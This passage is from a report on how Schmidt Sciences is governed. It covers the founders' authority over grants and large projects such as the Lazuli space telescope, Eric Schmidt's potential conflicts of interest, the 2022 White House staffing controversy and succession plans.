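| AI2050 co-chairs | Eric Schmidt and James Manyika | Shape the program's themes; their part in choosing fellows is unpublished |
| AI2050 expert group | The kinds of people invited in 2022 | Seems to have been advisory, and may no longer exist |
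| AI2050 expert reviewers | No names | Apparently advise on candidates |
| AI2050 review committee | No names | Evaluates future directions; its powers are unpublished |
| External reviewers for Science of Trustworthy AI | No names | Evaluate proposals with staff; the call does not give them the final decision |
| Experts consulted on the research agenda | Their sectors | Advised on research priorities |
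| Partners in the joint call | All four organizations | Share in considering applications; each apparently decides on its own money |

Schmidt Sciences' FAQs mention no scientific advisory board for the organization as a whole. If one exists, it has no visible role in the AI programs. Research funders often keep reviewers anonymous so they can criticize a proposal without fear of offending a colleague. But anonymity also prevents outsiders from checking whether reviewers have ties to applicants or AI companies.

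Schmidt Sciences has not published who approves its awards. It could be the Fund's board, Feldman, Greaves or the staff below them. Its rules require "the program manager or other office" to approve the indirect cost rate in advance, but they don't specify who approves the award itself.

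## How much control do the founders keep, and what limits it?

The Schmidts have final legal authority over Schmidt Sciences, and its budget depends largely on their gifts. They appear to decide its biggest commitments themselves. It is much less clear whether they choose individual AI grants.

### Legal authority, budgets and individual grants

The founders are the Fund's only directors, so together they can replace the president, close a center or end a program without anyone else's consent. The Fund would still have to honor agreements it has signed.

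The founders' influence over budgets and priorities is clearest in large commitments, such as the $125 million they pledged to AI2050. They also helped decide whether to build a set of observatories, discussed below.

Schmidt Sciences hasn't published who approves individual grants or what role Eric Schmidt, who co-chairs AI2050, plays in choosing its fellows.

The founders probably have too little time to examine most grants closely. The Fund made 379 awards in 2024, and each founder reported working about an hour a week as a director. If they had spent all of that time on grants, each would have had about eight minutes per award. That hour may not include Eric Schmidt's work for AI2050.

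A founder can still steer grants by taking a personal interest in a subject. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Wendy Schmidt Gives Big to Protect the Ocean and Fight Climate Change* (2022) describes an example at the couple's other large charity, the Schmidt Family Foundation. In January 2018 Wendy Schmidt met A-dae Romero-Briones, an expert on Native American food systems, at a staff book club. Schmidt asked her to spend several days teaching the staff, and about a dozen of them visited tribal communities that June. The foundation later expanded its grants to Indigenous groups, partly because of those visits. But Wendy Schmidt is president of that foundation, while someone else is president of Schmidt Sciences.

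### How the founders divide their attention

Eric Schmidt spends much of his time on AI and space. He told Fortune (2026) that his friend and mentor Henry Kissinger believed periods of major change demand "responsibility and action, not detachment", and that this belief shapes his own approach to AI. He is executive chairman and chief executive of the rocket company Relativity Space, according to Broad Institute's *Eric E. Schmidt* (2025).

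Wendy Schmidt focuses particularly on the ocean. She leads both the family foundation and the Schmidt Ocean Institute, which gives scientists free use of a research ship. The couple had given the institute more than $360 million by 2022. The family foundation opposes new fossil fuel development and supports renewable energy and sustainable farming. Schmidt Sciences' *Eric and Wendy Schmidt* credits her with leading the couple's philanthropy since 2006.

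Her interests are closest to the work of Schmidt Sciences' climate center, which announced funding for five ocean research projects in June 2024. In her June 2026 essay *Three centuries of science is something to celebrate* (Schmidt, 2026), she also argued that philanthropy can support researchers who work to keep AI systems "accountable, ethical and transparent". That fits the AI Institute's programs, but she doesn't claim to direct them.

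### The observatory system

In January 2026 Schmidt Sciences announced the Eric and Wendy Schmidt Observatory System, made up of a space telescope called Lazuli and three arrays of smaller instruments on the ground. This is the best-documented large decision at Schmidt Sciences.

The ideas for the telescopes came from outside scientists. According to Astronomy's *Eric and Wendy Schmidt to fund space telescope, three ground-based observatories* (2026), a team led by Nobel-winning physicist Saul Perlmutter first proposed the space mission, and university teams were already developing the ground arrays.

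The space telescope's design changed substantially before it was approved. Roy, Feldman and colleagues (2026), in *The Lazuli Space Observatory*, trace the telescope to a concept that Perlmutter and others published in 2020. The University of California, Berkeley, led a feasibility study, and the team explored designs for a 6.5-meter telescope, which proved infeasible within the limits on time, risk and money. In late 2024 the project switched to a 3-meter telescope with a broader science program, and this design won approval for construction in mid-2025.

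Schmidt Sciences at first planned to pay only for the riskiest early work on the ground arrays, hoping the projects could then compete for public funding. Arpita Roy, who directs the astrophysics and space center, told Astronomy that this route "didn't really work out". Over the following year, she said, the staff had been trying to "decide and discuss with our founders" whether to build the observatories at full scale.

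Roy doesn't say who made the final decision, and her paper doesn't identify who approved Lazuli. Astronomy's reporter says the Schmidts approved the ground arrays. Given the cost and the founders' legal position, all four projects very likely needed their agreement.

Schmidt Sciences manages the system. Pete Klupar leads the engineering team for Lazuli, and the University of Arizona is building two of its three instruments. On the ground, the work is in university hands:

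- The University of North Carolina leads the Argus Array, which will combine more than 1,000 small telescopes to watch the northern sky continuously. The British financial trader Alex Gerko is paying half of its cost.
- Caltech leads the Deep Synoptic Array, a group of 1,650 radio dishes in Nevada.
- The University of Arizona leads the Large Fiber Array Spectroscopic Telescope, which will study faint objects by splitting their light into its component colors.

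Schmidt Sciences has not published a budget. Roy put the space telescope's cost in the "hundreds of millions" of dollars and said the ground arrays together would cost less than that. Universe Today's *Can Philanthropy Fast-Track a Flagship Telescope?* puts the cost of the space telescope, Lazuli, at $500 million. That is four times what the founders committed to AI2050 and 50 times the $10 million AI safety program that Schmidt Sciences launched in February 2025. The founders' close involvement in a project of that size is therefore weak evidence of how the organization handles a $300,000 grant for AI safety research.

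### Outside interests and conflicts

Several of Eric Schmidt's other positions overlap with the work of Schmidt Sciences. The table draws on his Broad Institute biography, the Fortune interview, Schmidt Sciences' *Eric Schmidt* page and Caltech's *Dr. Eric Schmidt Elected as Chair of the Board of Trustees* (2026).

| Organization | His role | Overlap |
|---|---|---|
| SandboxAQ, an AI and quantum technology company | Chairman since 2022 | Schmidt Sciences funds AI research |
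| Bolt Data & Energy, a developer of data center campuses | Launched the company | AI growth increases demand for data centers |
| Relativity Space | Executive chairman and chief executive | Schmidt Sciences needs a rocket for Lazuli |
| Special Competitive Studies Project | Founder and chair | It makes recommendations on AI policy, and the Fund houses it |
| Caltech | Chair of the trustees since October 31, 2026 | It leads the Deep Synoptic Array |
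| Broad Institute, a biomedical research center | Chair of the trustees | The Schmidts gave it $150 million in 2021 |

He has also had AI investments. In a January 2023 letter about conflicts of interest, Senator Charles Grassley, a Republican from Iowa, cited press reports that Schmidt had invested in Google, the data-science company Abacus.AI and Rebellion Defense, a defense contractor that works on AI (Grassley, 2023). These holdings may have changed since.

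The other co-chair of AI2050, James Manyika, is a senior vice president at Google. Both co-chairs therefore have ties to a leading AI developer, while their program funds research on AI safety and AI's effects on society. Such research could lead to rules or public pressure that cost AI companies money. A funder with a stake in those companies might favor projects that make AI products more reliable over projects that support restricting them. This could happen unintentionally, through the choice of nominators or the wording of a research agenda. But an investor in AI also has reason to want the technology to be safe and trusted.

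Schmidt's policy work brings him into contact with researchers his program funds. In March 2025 he joined Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety and Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of the data company Scale AI, in a public warning about the race to build superintelligent AI. They said that treating it like the wartime atomic bomb program could backfire, as Nolan (2025) reported in *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt sounds the alarm over a ‘Manhattan Project’*. Hendrycks is also an AI2050 fellow. A conflict-of-interest rule would normally address this kind of relationship, though their collaboration doesn't show that Schmidt chose him for the fellowship.

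Schmidt Sciences' biography of its founder lists his SandboxAQ and policy posts, but not whether he steps aside from any AI2050 decisions. The Fund's tax return doesn't show this either. The IRS asks public charities whether they have a written conflict-of-interest policy, but its form for private foundations doesn't include that question.

The rocket is a more concrete problem. Space Launch Now's *Lazuli Space Telescope* (2026), an entry in a launch database, lists Lazuli on Relativity's Terran R. Schmidt Sciences' technical paper does not confirm this and describes a telescope that fits several rockets. If the Schmidts own more than 35% of Relativity's voting power, the self-dealing rules would normally stop the Fund from paying the company for a launch, even at a discount, but Relativity could provide the launch for free.

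Relativity also plans to send an orbiter to Mars in 2028. Space Daily's *In June 2026, Relativity Space — the rocket company Eric Schmidt took over* (2026) reports that a philanthropic backer will pay for the mission. The company has declined to name the backer, so it is unclear whether any Schmidt charity is involved.

### The White House controversy of 2022

In March 2022 Politico reported that Schmidt Futures had indirectly paid the salaries of two employees of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, which advises the president. According to Business Insider's summary of the investigation, *Ex-Google CEO Eric Schmidt's charity paid salaries of 2 Biden science advisors* (2022), more than a dozen of the office's officials had some association with Schmidt. In internal emails, Rachel Wallace, then the office's general counsel, and other lawyers there had regularly flagged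 possible conflicts of interest. Wallace told Politico they were "increasingly concerned" about the influence Schmidt Futures could have through these staff.

The arrangement relied on a federal program that lets agencies borrow staff paid by an outside organization. Schmidt Futures reportedly could not pay for these posts directly because it was a limited liability company, so it gave money to the Federation of American Scientists, a nonprofit whose Day One Project placed and paid the fellows. One fellow, Marc Aidinoff, became the science office's acting chief of staff after six weeks, and his fellowship then ended. Politico reported in a second article in December 2022 that Schmidt had helped fund the salaries of more than two dozen officials across the Biden administration.

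Schmidt Futures' *Statement on Science Funding* (2022) denied any undue influence. It said Schmidt Futures was one of 20 contributors to the fellowship fund, a neutral party ran the fund, and Schmidt Futures had no control over specific appointments. It added that the government had used pooled philanthropic money to staff science posts for more than 25 years. A spokesperson for the White House office said its lawyers review new staff for conflicts of interest and tell them when to stay out of a decision. Schmidt told CNBC that the report was "largely false", according to the Chronicle of Philanthropy.

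In August 2021, a White House official wrote in an email that the Department of Energy had "secured Schmidt Futures as a funding source for Marc", according to Grassley's account of Politico's reporting. The email makes the denial of control harder to accept in full because it suggests officials connected the money with a particular person, although it doesn't show that Schmidt Futures chose him. Grassley asked the science office for its records on the arrangement by January 24, 2023.

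In *Playing Both Sides*, an analysis for the privacy group EPIC, Winters (2022) objected that Schmidt was helping to craft American AI policy while "heavily invested in AI companies". *Working the Refs*, a report by the watchdog Tech Transparency Project, adds that he has called for government spending that could go to companies he has invested in.

The controversy was about government jobs and predates Schmidt Sciences. It is evidence that the founders' money can reach policymakers through an intermediary, but not that either founder has steered or blocked an AI safety grant.

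### Arguments over founder control

Klupar said in January that having the Schmidts as a "sole shareholder" prevents "analysis paralysis" and lets the staff take calculated risks that others can't. Wendy Schmidt argues in her June essay that philanthropy should take risks that government and industry almost never do, and should publish its failures as well as its successes.

Lazuli partly supports them. Its builders want to launch within three to five years of starting detailed planning. Ewan Douglas, who leads the coronagraph team at Arizona, said that the equivalent technology on NASA's James Webb Space Telescope was more than 15 years old at launch. But even with a single funder, about five years passed between Perlmutter's concept and construction approval. In January 2026 the team was aiming for a 2028 launch, while *27 Exoplanet Targets for the World's First Private Space Telescope*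 (Gough, 2026) gives 2029. No one will know whether accepting more risk has worked until the telescope is in orbit.

Founders can also make long commitments because they don't depend on a yearly vote in Congress. Schmidt Sciences plans to run the ground observatories for three to five years. The astronomer Melodie Kao welcomed the private money but worried that this was too short, because finding planets with long orbits can take longer. Roy replied that the observatories should run for "defined useful lifetimes" before the organization moves on to "the next exciting thing".

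The main argument against founder control is that it lets a few donors set the direction of research. Jordan Bimm, a historian of science at the University of Chicago, made this argument in Scientific American's *The First-Ever Private Space Telescope Could Launch before Decade’s End*. He said foundations are now "laying out an agenda", which used to be the government's role, and that whoever pays can determine what people study and perhaps who benefits.

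Stuart Feldman replies that Schmidt Sciences fills gaps that public agencies "really aren't designed for" and does not replace them. The organization also promises open data and says it will award telescope time on merit, with none reserved for the teams that build the instruments. Kao called the open data "very admirable" because private funders often attract criticism for picking winners and losers. Ashley Enrici, who studies philanthropy at Indiana University, has similarly said that the Schmidt Ocean Institute's insistence on sharing findings helps inform government policy and the public.

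Openness does more to address concerns about who benefits from research than about who sets its agenda. Anyone may use the telescope's data, but the public had no vote on whether to build it. Similarly, published AI safety results help the whole field, but a funder's research agenda still influences which questions researchers can afford to study.

### What limits the founders in practice

Tax law restricts self-dealing but leaves the choice of projects to the founders. Outsiders can check the Fund's spending in its public returns, but a commitment made in early 2026 might not appear in one until November 2027. The returns also contain less detail about projects that the organization runs itself. They list each grant, but a foundation only has to summarize its largest in-house programs, so Lazuli's costs may be harder to trace than a grant to a university.

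Outside reviewers give the staff expert grounds for turning down a weak proposal, even one that a founder likes. This probably limits the founders' control in the open calls, because approving a project that reviewers had rated poorly would be awkward. The limit is weaker when the founders commit money to a large project before any open competition.

Co-funders have more leverage because they can withdraw their money. Gerko's half of the funding for the Argus Array gives him a strong bargaining position, although his agreement with Schmidt Sciences is not public. In the joint call on AI agents, the other four funders share the review, so Schmidt Sciences can't set the terms alone. But the founders are rich enough to pay for most projects without partners.

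Universities employ the researchers and can refuse a gift if they dislike its conditions. Schmidt Sciences also needs the universities' expertise to build its observatories. However, Eric Schmidt now chairs the board of trustees at Caltech, which receives money from his foundation. Caltech can act as an independent check on him only if he stays out of decisions about those grants.

### Succession

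In 2022 the Chronicle of Philanthropy reported that the Schmidts' only definite plan was to spend down their giving vehicles during their lifetimes. Wendy Schmidt said, "I'm not a person who makes five- or 10-year plans." Schmidt Sciences did not exist yet, and the couple may have changed their minds since. If the plan still holds, Schmidt Sciences will not be a permanent institution like the Ford or Rockefeller foundations.

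If one founder died or became unable to serve, the other would be the Fund's only director until someone filled the vacancy. The bylaws should set out how to fill it.

Some of the commitments run well into the future. Lazuli, for example, has a planned life of three years after launch but will carry enough supplies for a ten-year extended mission. If it launches in 2029 and lasts that long, Eric Schmidt will be in his eighties when it ends. The founders' original five-year commitment to AI2050 ends sooner, in February 2027.
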